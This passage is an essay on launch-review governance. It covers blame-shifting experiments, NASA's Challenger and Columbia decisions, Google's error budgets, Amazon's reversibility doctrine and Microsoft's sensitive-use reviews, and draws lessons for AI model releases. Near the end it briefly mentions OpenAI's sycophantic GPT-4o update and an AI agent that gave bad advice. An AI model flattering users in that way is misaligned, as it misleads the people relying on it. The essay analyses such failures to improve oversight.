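Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting players pay to punish others in their group. In each group of four, player A could divide 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to player B, and give 1 to each of the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the other two players, chosen at random, could spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group. Each point was worth about $2.40.

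When A chose the unequal division, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A delegated and B chose the unequal division, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. The A players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Delegating also gave A the highest expected score, at 5.93 points, against 4.80 for dividing equally and 4.73 for dividing unequally. In a version with ten rounds, players did not learn to punish delegators more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

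Delegation shifted the blame but did not make outcomes worse. With punishment possible, the unequal division occurred in 39% of groups where A could delegate and 38% where A could not, because most Bs who received the choice divided the points equally.

The players had no ranks, and A and B differed only in which of them started with the right to decide. The result should therefore apply as much to a team that escalates an awkward decision as to a chief executive who leaves it to the team. Either might pass the decision on because someone else is better placed to make it, or just so that someone else has to answer for it.

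*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports an experiment in which people evaded blame by delegating to intermediaries who had no real power. An executive who has already decided to ship could similarly evade blame by consulting a safety committee that cannot block the release.

Evidence on delegating a choice to something other than a person is mixed. When Bartling and Fischbacher let A leave the choice to a die and the roll produced the unequal division, A lost 2.98 points, more than after delegating to a person but less than after choosing that division directly. But *Hiding Behind Machines* found that people rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Developers that use an automated test to decide whether a model passes may want to name someone who answers for the result.

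To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher propose dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose observers think there is a 40% chance that an unsafe model will be released. The chief executive then delegates the decision to a team that observers think has an 80% chance of releasing it, and the team releases it. The chief executive raised the probability by 40 percentage points and the team by the remaining 20, so the chief executive bears two-thirds of the responsibility. This measure explained the punishments better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or what the players intended. It also seems a fair way to judge a real delegation, since it depends on whether the new decision-maker was more likely to get the decision wrong.

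### Choosing someone who will do it

Participants in that experiment could not choose their B, but executives choose the people who report to them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either decided how much money to share with a stranger or hired an agent to decide for them. The strangers received less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarize the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person delegating feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders. By the same logic, an executive who does not want to order a team to cut testing short can appoint a manager who will do so without being told.

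By contrast, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found that people who chose to make the decision themselves gave away less than agents did under delegation. Perhaps the people most eager to keep such a decision already know that they want the money. Since most of Bartling and Fischbacher's Bs also chose fairly, I would not conclude that delegation itself makes people behave worse. How the principal picks the agent probably matters more.

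Szymczak (2026) studied agents who work for a flat wage and whose choices affect a third party. The principals set ethically constrained targets, but the agents' transfers to the third party were negative on average, and agents with more prosocial traits gave no more than other agents. The contract's terms influenced what agents did, even though nobody could enforce them. This is a reason to write down what a team may do with a doubtful result, rather than rely on hiring conscientious people.

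Being given a decision may not motivate people either. *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013) reports an experiment with 130 participants in which agents regarded the decision as a burden. It found no support for the idea that they work harder in return. Extra effort by the subordinate is one of the main benefits of delegating in Aghion and Tirole's model, but a company should not take it for granted.

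### Accountability that improves judgment

Making people answer for their decisions, the obvious remedy for weakened responsibility, can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, according to the research review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). The psychologist Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only if people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect but whose views they do not know, and if they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

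People who know their audience's view can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already taken a position tend to look for ways to defend it. Someone who doesn't know the audience's view and hasn't yet taken a position has to anticipate objections from every side, which means thinking about the weaknesses of their own view.

Launch reviews easily violate these conditions. The team usually knows that the chief executive hopes to ship, and it may have recommended a release before the review begins. Having to face senior people may then improve the team's arguments but not its judgment. It would probably help more to tell evaluators, before testing begins, that a respected reviewer who has expressed no opinion will question them about the results.

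A company also has to choose what people answer for. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares accountability for outcomes with accountability for process, using intelligence analysts as its example. Judging analysts by outcomes can punish bad luck and encourage them to herd together on the theory that they can't all be fired. It also invites manipulation. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they altered the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which hurt the company as a whole.

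Judging people by process can lead them to put their effort into looking rigorous. Reviewers may also miss errors because they all think alike or because someone senior has intimidated them. Tetlock and Mellers see outcome accountability as a partial protection, since it can reward dissenters who turn out to be right. That protection is weak in safety work because successful objections are seldom proved right.

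### From students to professionals

An engineer deciding whether to delay a launch knows more than a student who gives up €10 among strangers, and has a reputation to protect and colleagues to face the next day. The harm from a launch is also usually uncertain, whereas Falk and colleagues told participants exactly what would happen to the mice. Professional pride and the prospect of serious harm could make the engineer more careful than the student. Career pressure could make the engineer less careful, and the engineer may have far more than €10 to lose by objecting.

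The evidence gives little reason to expect experience to make professionals immune to these effects. Selfish choices in groups became more common in the second round of the charity experiment, and players learned over ten rounds to delegate more. However, both sets of participants were students, and neither received the training that a safety reviewer might.

*Do the Right Thing* tested account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in laboratory studies. Accountability could lead managers to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A product manager who answers to a launch team and a safety researcher who answers to other safety researchers could therefore read the same test result differently,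 and bringing both into the meeting would not by itself make either more accurate.

### Why employees keep quiet

Participants in these experiments always had a way to act, whereas employees with a doubt must first decide whether to mention it. In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that silence can spread across a whole organization when managers fear negative feedback and believe that they know best or that disagreement is unhealthy. Employees notice this and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article does not test this theory, but the theory explains how managers could sincerely believe that nobody had objections.

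In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to study employees' unspoken rules about speaking up. They found that people stay quiet partly because of general beliefs about bosses, which can persist even under a boss who welcomes criticism. For example, employees may believe that they need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they should not embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head, and that speaking up harms their careers.

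The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up is especially harmful in safety work, where the earliest sign of trouble is often a vague impression, like that of the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. NASA engineers also kept quiet about doubts they could not prove. Employees who believe they should not go over their boss's head will not take a warning past a manager who has dismissed it, even if the written policy allows this. A company can partly avoid the problem by having reviewers ask each tester directly for doubts, including unproven ones, so that nobody has to break an unspoken rule to report them.

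## NASA's launch reviews before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Both had gone through a long series of formal reviews, and in both cases engineers had raised concerns about the fault before the crew died.

### What each level certified

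The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a Flight Readiness Review with four levels. At Level IV, the lowest, contractors certified in writing that the parts they supplied were ready to fly. Morton Thiokol did this for the solid rocket boosters. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed these certificates. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, also held several briefings of its own. At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, received endorsements for every part of the shuttle. At Level I, Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired a final conference about two weeks before launch. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over and asked for any new concerns.

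NASA's policy called for reviewers to learn enough about past anomalies and unsolved problems to judge independently. Critical problems were supposed to go to Level I. Project managers also had to tell Level II about any launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem must be resolved or explained before the next flight.

In practice, the senior reviewers' judgment was hardly independent. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that they depended on the project groups for data and analysis, so each review mostly ratified the one below it. Engineers attended only the lower-level reviews. Moore had the formal authority to launch, but Marshall and Thiokol had the real authority on booster seals.

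### Fourteen flights with damaged seals

Each booster was built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them. Similar seals closed the nozzle joint. The O-rings were about 0.28 inches thick, and the designers expected that hot gas would never touch them. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights, and hot gas had touched the O-rings on 14 of those flights.

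The table gives the deepest erosion of a primary O-ring on each of these flights, and other notable damage. "Field" joints are those between segments, the type that failed on Challenger. The last column shows what officials at the next Level I review were told, according to the Rogers Commission.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage (erosion in inches) | What Level I heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
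| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70°F | 0.053, field | Nothing |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67°F | Heat marks, nozzle | Nothing |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57°F | 0.040, field | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63°F | 0.034, nozzle; heat marks, field | Nothing |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70°F | 0.046, nozzle; first soot past a primary O-ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53°F | 0.038, field; worst soot so far | "Acceptable risk" |
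| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67°F | 0.068, nozzle | Nothing |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75°F | 0.171, nozzle; backup O-ring eroded 0.032 | Problem "closed" |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 70°F | 0.023, nozzle; soot | Nothing |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | 81°F | Heat marks, nozzle | No nozzle seal damage |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 76°F | 0.064, nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75°F | 0.075, nozzle; soot in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
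| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76°F | 0.039, nozzle; soot | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58°F | 0.011, nozzle; soot; 0.004, field | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The original standard allowed no O-ring erosion. After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. Reviewers accepted erosion because of that margin of about 5%. Erosion on flight 51-B then reached 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, because the primary O-ring never sealed. Marshall blamed a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a bad seal, prescribed a higher pressure and accepted some erosion of the backup O-ring too. From then on, reviewers compared damage mainly with earlier damage, and almost any new erosion would fall within what had already been seen. An AI developer that judges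 each new model's test results against its previous model's, rather than against a fixed limit, could gradually come to accept worse results in the same way.

In December 1982, Marshall officially stopped relying on the backup O-ring in the field joint, reclassifying the joint as one where failure of the primary O-ring alone could destroy the shuttle. Level I waived the rule requiring a reliable backup in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Yet reviewers continued to cite the backup as a reason to accept damage to the primary O-ring.

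After flight 51-B, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights. The constraint stopped no launches because the manager who imposed it could also lift it. Managers at Levels I and II apparently never knew it existed. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, though nobody had solved it. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff then mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch.

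Information about cold was also dropped before it reached senior review. Flight 51-C had the coldest joints so far, at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's next briefing to Marshall concluded that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the 18-page briefing reached Level I, it had shrunk to a page or two and no longer mentioned temperature. Later that year Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to reproduce the joint's movement at ignition. A booster joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

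### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., they told Marshall they favored a delay. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the decision not to escalate the matter to Level II was his.

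A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission was somewhat surprised to discover that nobody had invited a safety representative. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would respond too slowly. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. When somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past an O-ring at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that much more had leaked at 53°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

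Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol manager in charge of the boosters, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data and objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He later acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

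Hardy's remark matters because it meant that Thiokol effectively had a stop right. It only had to repeat its answer.

Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, using photographs of the soot and a sketch of the joint, until each saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

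When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed and heard no answer, though at least two people listening disagreed. Experiments on silence suggest that asking a group an open question after its leaders have spoken is a poor way to find dissent. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster faxed it.

Around midnight, Reinartz and Mulloy called Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that the seals were a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director did not know of Thiokol's objection before the launch. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

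Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Under this standard, inconclusive data counted in favor of launching, so the launch could go ahead without anyone proving the engineers wrong.

The data linked cold to joint damage more clearly than the managers realized. They compared only the flights with damaged field joints, whose temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. The higher leak-test pressure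 probably also increased damage by blowing holes in the joints' protective putty. But even among the 15 flights after NASA first raised the field-joint test to its highest pressure, the corresponding chance is only about 1 in 90. Nobody at either organization had made this comparison, although the teams already knew enough to make it.

### Would the top level have stopped it?

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. That is easy to say after an accident, however, and another warning did reach Aldrich that morning.

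Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight. At 9 a.m., Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told the Mission Management Team that it could not assure a safe launch because nobody knew where the ice would go. NASA's own engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter or do little damage, and Aldrich decided to proceed. Rockwell never used the words "no-go". The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also criticized NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

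Aldrich treated Rockwell's doubt about the ice much as Marshall had treated Thiokol's about the O-rings, although the ice did not cause the accident. If Reinartz had escalated the O-ring dispute, Aldrich might have heard a clear recommendation against launching and called it off, or he might equally have heard that Thiokol could not quantify its concern and that Marshall disagreed.

### A flawed process or a drifting standard

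The Commission concluded that the decision process was flawed. It blamed Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and found that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

According to Columbia Magazine, Vaughan chose the Challenger case because it looked like misconduct by calculating managers, but she changed her mind when she read the original documents and saw that the Commission had misunderstood the managers' technical language. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA followed the rules, but what they counted as a danger had gradually changed. This normalization of deviance differs from knowingly cutting corners because the people involved no longer see the practice as deviant.

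Vaughan describes how the warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, since a flight without damage might follow one with damage and suggest that the latest fix had worked. Others seemed to come from freak circumstances, such as record cold in Florida. Once damage became frequent, it looked like normal behavior for the booster. The process was also sustained by what Vaughan calls a "culture of production", in which everyone regarded meeting schedules and budgets as part of good work, so NASA would halt flights for an obvious danger but not for an ambiguous one. Another factor was "structural secrecy", in which the organization's divisions and its reliance on summaries kept those overseeing a problem from seeing how serious it was, even if nobody was hiding anything.

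Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. Marshall presented erosion openly to Level I in 1984, with calculations and test results, and in August 1985 NASA headquarters received a full history of the damage. The Commission considered that history detailed enough to require action before the next flight. Yet the Thiokol and Marshall managers who presented it had concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly told the Commission he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions. Concealment can't explain why people who had seen the data, including some who later objected, accepted the flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, gave an explanation close to Vaughan's when he compared the flights to Russian roulette, with each survival taken as a reason to lower the standard.

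Other evidence supports the Commission's account. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall did not. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!" Neither man had come to see the damage as normal. Reinartz also kept the dispute from Aldrich against his own deputy's advice. Vaughan's theory therefore better explains the years of acceptance, while the Commission's better explains the last night, when managers overrode people who recognized a danger.

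The remedy depends on which of these readings is correct. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, included engineers at every level of the review, and created a safety office at headquarters. If bad managers had been the main cause, these changes should have made another accident much less likely.

### Columbia

Insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam from the left bipod ramp had come off on 10% of the flights with visible evidence. After a piece struck a booster in October 2002, managers ordered a study but did not require it to be finished before the next launches. Similarly, in 1984 Level I asked for a review of the O-rings but let flights continue in the meantime.

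On 16 January 2003, foam from that spot hit Columbia's left wing. According to *Self evaluation tool*, a safety guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reviewers saw the strike on launch video the next day but could not convince the program's managers that it was dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) identified three requests for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, but none led to any images. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, and the engineers assessing the damage could not show that they needed them without knowing how bad the damage was. Once again, engineers had to prove that something was unsafe. The wing failed during reentry 16 days after launch.

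NASA said in its defense that since Challenger, even junior employees had been able to halt a launch by raising a safety concern in preflight reviews, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. That right was of little help with foam, because hardly anyone still thought of foam as a reason to stop. It was no help once Columbia was in orbit, when engineers needed the authority to order an inspection, which would have cost far less than canceling a mission. An AI developer could similarly give its evaluators the right to run another test without first showing that the model is dangerous.

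The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and verify launch readiness. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. The safety office created after Challenger had been weaker. Vaughan notes that it never gained the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and that safety staff at each NASA center still depended on the activities they oversaw for funding.

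The Columbia accident strengthens Vaughan's case, since the pattern returned under different managers. The board's agreement with her is weaker evidence than it may seem, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer.

### Aircraft carriers and the right to stop

Researchers at Berkeley used the term "high-reliability organizations" for those that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. The best-known example is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might review the decision later but did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

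This is evidence against the idea that a strict hierarchy must silence the people at the bottom, but it has limits. The researchers chose organizations that were already successful, so they could not show that others with the same rule fared worse. A carrier also launches and lands aircraft many times a day, which gives its crew constant practice and quick feedback, while the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch.

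In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, so the people closest to a fault need freedom to investigate and respond. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next with little slack, so people have to carry out a prepared response immediately, which calls for central control. A system with both properties, such as a nuclear power plant, needs local and central control at once. Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both, and that society should abandon some of these technologies.

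The carrier's rule avoids part of this conflict by letting many people on the spot stop flights while only senior officers can order them. A sailor needs to know only that something looks wrong, but someone who orders a launch has to know that everything else is ready. Current proposals for go/no-go polls at AI developers divide authority the same way. The carrier's rule does not fully answer Perrow, because stopping is not always possible or safe. Aircraft already in the air still have to land, and Columbia could not stay in orbit indefinitely.

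NASA could have postponed Challenger's launch. Two engineers were still objecting when Thiokol's managers took over the discussion, and if either could have halted the launch alone, the managers could not have settled the matter in private. Boisjoly, one of the two, made full use of his right to be heard, and he testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

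Giving everyone the right to stop a launch would also cause many mistaken halts. If each of the 34 people on the call mistakenly halted 3% of safe launches, independently of the others, about 64% of safe launches would be halted at least once. An organization can tolerate this only if most halts are short, so someone must be able to lift them quickly. If that person had been Mulloy, the launch would probably have gone ahead that morning anyway. The technical authority that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed would have been a better choice, because it would have had to answer the engineers' objection without also having to meet the launch date.

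## Launch reviews and error budgets in software companies

Google sometimes makes 70 launches a week, according to its *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, counting any new code that changes an application in a way outsiders can see. Software companies have therefore had far more practice than NASA at deciding when to release something, and AI developers inherited many of their methods. But most software failures do less damage than a failed shuttle launch, and engineers can usually undo the change that caused them.

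### Google's launch coordination

In Google's early years, its engineering staff doubled annually, and new teams risked repeating their predecessors' mistakes. A few experienced engineers volunteered to advise teams before launches, and in 2004 Google set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers. They belonged to site reliability engineering, the department that keeps Google's services running, so they had an incentive to put reliability first. But they were also responsible for speeding up launches, unlike the technical authority that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed for NASA.

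The review follows a checklist in which each question can lead to a task. If users could abuse a new service, for example, the team has to limit how many requests each user can make. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, also covers expected traffic six months ahead and what happens when a machine fails. The list grew so fast that at one point only a vice president could approve a new question. Google later asked that every question be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster.

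The product team builds the service and carries out the launch tasks, and the launch engineer approves launches that seem safe. The depth of the review depends on the risk. A feature that needs no new server program and adds less than 10% to traffic gets an almost trivial checklist. By 2008, about 30% of reviews were in this low-risk category. Riskier launches get the full review. For a product unlike any before it, such as Android, launch engineers consult specialists and may write a new checklist.

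If a team cuts corners to launch sooner, the launch engineer tells everyone with a stake in the launch what might fail and how likely that is. Google describes launch engineers as both gatekeepers and mediators but does not say who decides when a team rejects their verdict, so it is unclear whether a launch engineer who refuses to sign off can stop the launch or only strongly advise against it.

The published results mostly concern speed. One launch engineer handled 350 launches in three and a half years, or about two a week, from which Google estimates that the team of five handled more than 1,500. Google gives no failure rates for launches with and without review. It acknowledges that by 2009 launching a small new service had become notoriously difficult, and that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome, especially when they are short of time. Kirsch (2017) reported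 in *Reliable Launches at Scale* that Google had since turned the checklist into an automated self-service tool, which the launch engineers maintained. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which included the launch chapter, now has a completely rewritten edition that also covers the impact of AI.

In addition to the review, Google installs most updates in stages, first on a few machines, then throughout one data center, and then worldwide. If the new version causes problems at an early stage, software automatically restores the old one. These safeguards let a launch engineer approve a doubtful change, because a mistake will probably affect few users, and only briefly.

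### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure that a company agrees to tolerate over a set period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model policy for an imaginary mobile game. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 1,000 failures for every million requests. If the company measures time instead, the service can be down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. A target of 99.99% would allow only about 4 minutes.

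The team releases new versions as usual while it stays within the budget. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team must halt all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting changes removes the most common cause.

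This arrangement resembles the ceiling in the economic models of delegation. It also gives the team a reason to be careful, since a sloppy release this week could block its releases next week. Once the budget is used up, nobody has to prove that the next release is dangerous in order to stop it, and Thiokol's engineers would have been in a much stronger position under such a rule.

The period over which failures count affects how fair the rule is. If the budget resets on the first of each month, a team that exhausts it on the 2nd cannot release anything for four weeks, while a team with the same outage on the 30th waits only a day or so. Google Cloud (2018) therefore recommends a rolling period. It also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and some of the first releases afterwards will almost inevitably break.

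A limit fixed in advance still leaves room for argument. In a worked example from Google Cloud, an outage equivalent to about 30 minutes of total failure uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors use up the rest. But if the reliability engineers judge that this kind of problem is rare enough or has been dealt with adequately, they can treat the service as meeting its target again, and the team can keep releasing. Google Cloud designed the policy this way to favor fast development, which is sensible for most web services. However, it reintroduces the kind of discretion that Mulloy had over the shuttle's launch constraint, though it gives that discretion to reliability engineers rather than the project's own manager.

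### Amazon's one-way and two-way doors

In its 2015 letter to shareholders, Amazon distinguished "one-way doors", which are consequential decisions that are impossible or nearly impossible to reverse, from "two-way doors", which the company can undo. Amazon wants people to make the first kind slowly and after wide consultation, and wants individuals or small groups with good judgment to make the second kind quickly. It warned that large companies tend to use the slow process for everything, which makes them too averse to risk.

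Amazon repeated the distinction in its April 2025 letter, adding that the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors and that the people doing the work should feel they own those decisions. The letters imply that more senior people make one-way decisions but do not specify which level or body.

In *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, offered two ways to handle disputes. Someone who still disagrees after a frank discussion can "disagree and commit", as Bezos did when he let a team make a television show that he doubted. But if two teams have fundamentally different aims, they should escalate the dispute immediately, because otherwise whoever has more stamina will win.

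Quick escalation would suit a dispute between a product team and a safety group, but "disagree and commit" is riskier. The 2025 letter says dissenters should commit wholly once somebody has made the decision, and that "I told you so" has no currency at Amazon. A safety evaluator who commits wholly to a release may stop looking for signs that it was a mistake, just when the company most needs someone to look.

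Somebody also has to decide whether each decision is reversible. The team usually knows best whether it could undo a change, but it also benefits from calling the change reversible. Even when a company can reverse a change, it may not be able to reverse the effects. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, an outage on 2 March 2026 showed customers the wrong delivery times and reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders, which fixing the software would not by itself recover.

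That outage was one of several in early March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure responded by promising "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. The Safety Mag reports that for 90 days, engineers working on those systems need additional approvals and must document their changes.

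Press reports also claimed that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, but Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *Proceed with caution*). The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineer in that incident had followed bad advice an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the reports about the 90-day period are accurate, Amazon has temporarily taken some reversible decisions away from teams because too many were going wrong.

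Bezos was less worried about the opposite mistake of making irreversible decisions too lightly. In a footnote to the 2015 letter, he suggested that companies that habitually do this fail before they get large. This is reassuring only if the company itself suffers most of the damage. An AI developer whose model helps someone attack a third party might keep growing.

### Microsoft's sensitive uses

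According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft requires central review of any AI product whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria cover custom systems for customers as well as Microsoft's own products.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company escalates cases. An employee reports a case, and a local adviser investigates it with the central Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance from similar cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group of the Aether Committee, the company's advisory body on AI. The committee itself can take up harder cases and advise senior leaders, who decide those that are both novel and high-impact.

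The training page gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, for checking people into prison and for identifying prisoners as they moved around inside. The working group decided on each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, with human control and staff training. A single decision on the whole project would have either wrongly approved the traffic stops or, if the prison uses were safe, wrongly blocked them.

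Reviewers can also attach conditions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and kept drafts out of patients' records until a radiologist had approved them.

The product team still makes the first decision, because it has to recognize when a trigger applies. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard required teams to check each system against the definitions in an impact assessment and repeat the check at least once a year. For generative AI, Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. Meta has also automated some of its risk review. A team hoping to launch has less room to interpret a factual question, such as whether the product can send email without asking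 the user, than a question about whether the product is risky.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), product teams generally do the manual adversarial testing of their own systems, while an independent central team tests those that Microsoft designates as high-risk. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI board also reviewed some of OpenAI's models.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Over 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. These figures show that employees use the process, but they don't show how often it changes or stops a product. The training page says only that reviewers have at times advised teams not to proceed.

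### Where the methods fit AI models

Launch reviews and error budgets work best when failures are frequent enough to count, easy to measure and possible to reverse. Some failures of AI models meet all three conditions, such as slow responses and refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose a developer decides that its model may wrongly refuse at most one harmless request in 1,000. In a random sample of 100,000 harmless requests, a model at that limit would wrongly refuse about 100, give or take 20. If staff find 150 wrong refusals from a new version, it has almost certainly exceeded the limit, and the developer can restore the old version the same day. A chief executive has little reason to be involved in such a decision.

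An error budget can miss a reversible failure if nobody is measuring it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was close to what Amazon calls a two-way door, a decision that is easy to reverse. But an error budget based on OpenAI's measurements would have had plenty left, and the testers' unease would not have counted against it.

Error budgets don't work for rare catastrophes. If a developer tolerates one catastrophe in 1,000 years and a team's releases raise the rate to one in 100 years, there is still a 90% chance that nothing will happen in the next decade. The budget would then look untouched, even though the risk was ten times what the developer allowed. An untouched budget normally lets a team keep releasing, so using one for catastrophes would repeat NASA's mistake with the shuttle, which was to treat past flights without a disaster as evidence of safety.

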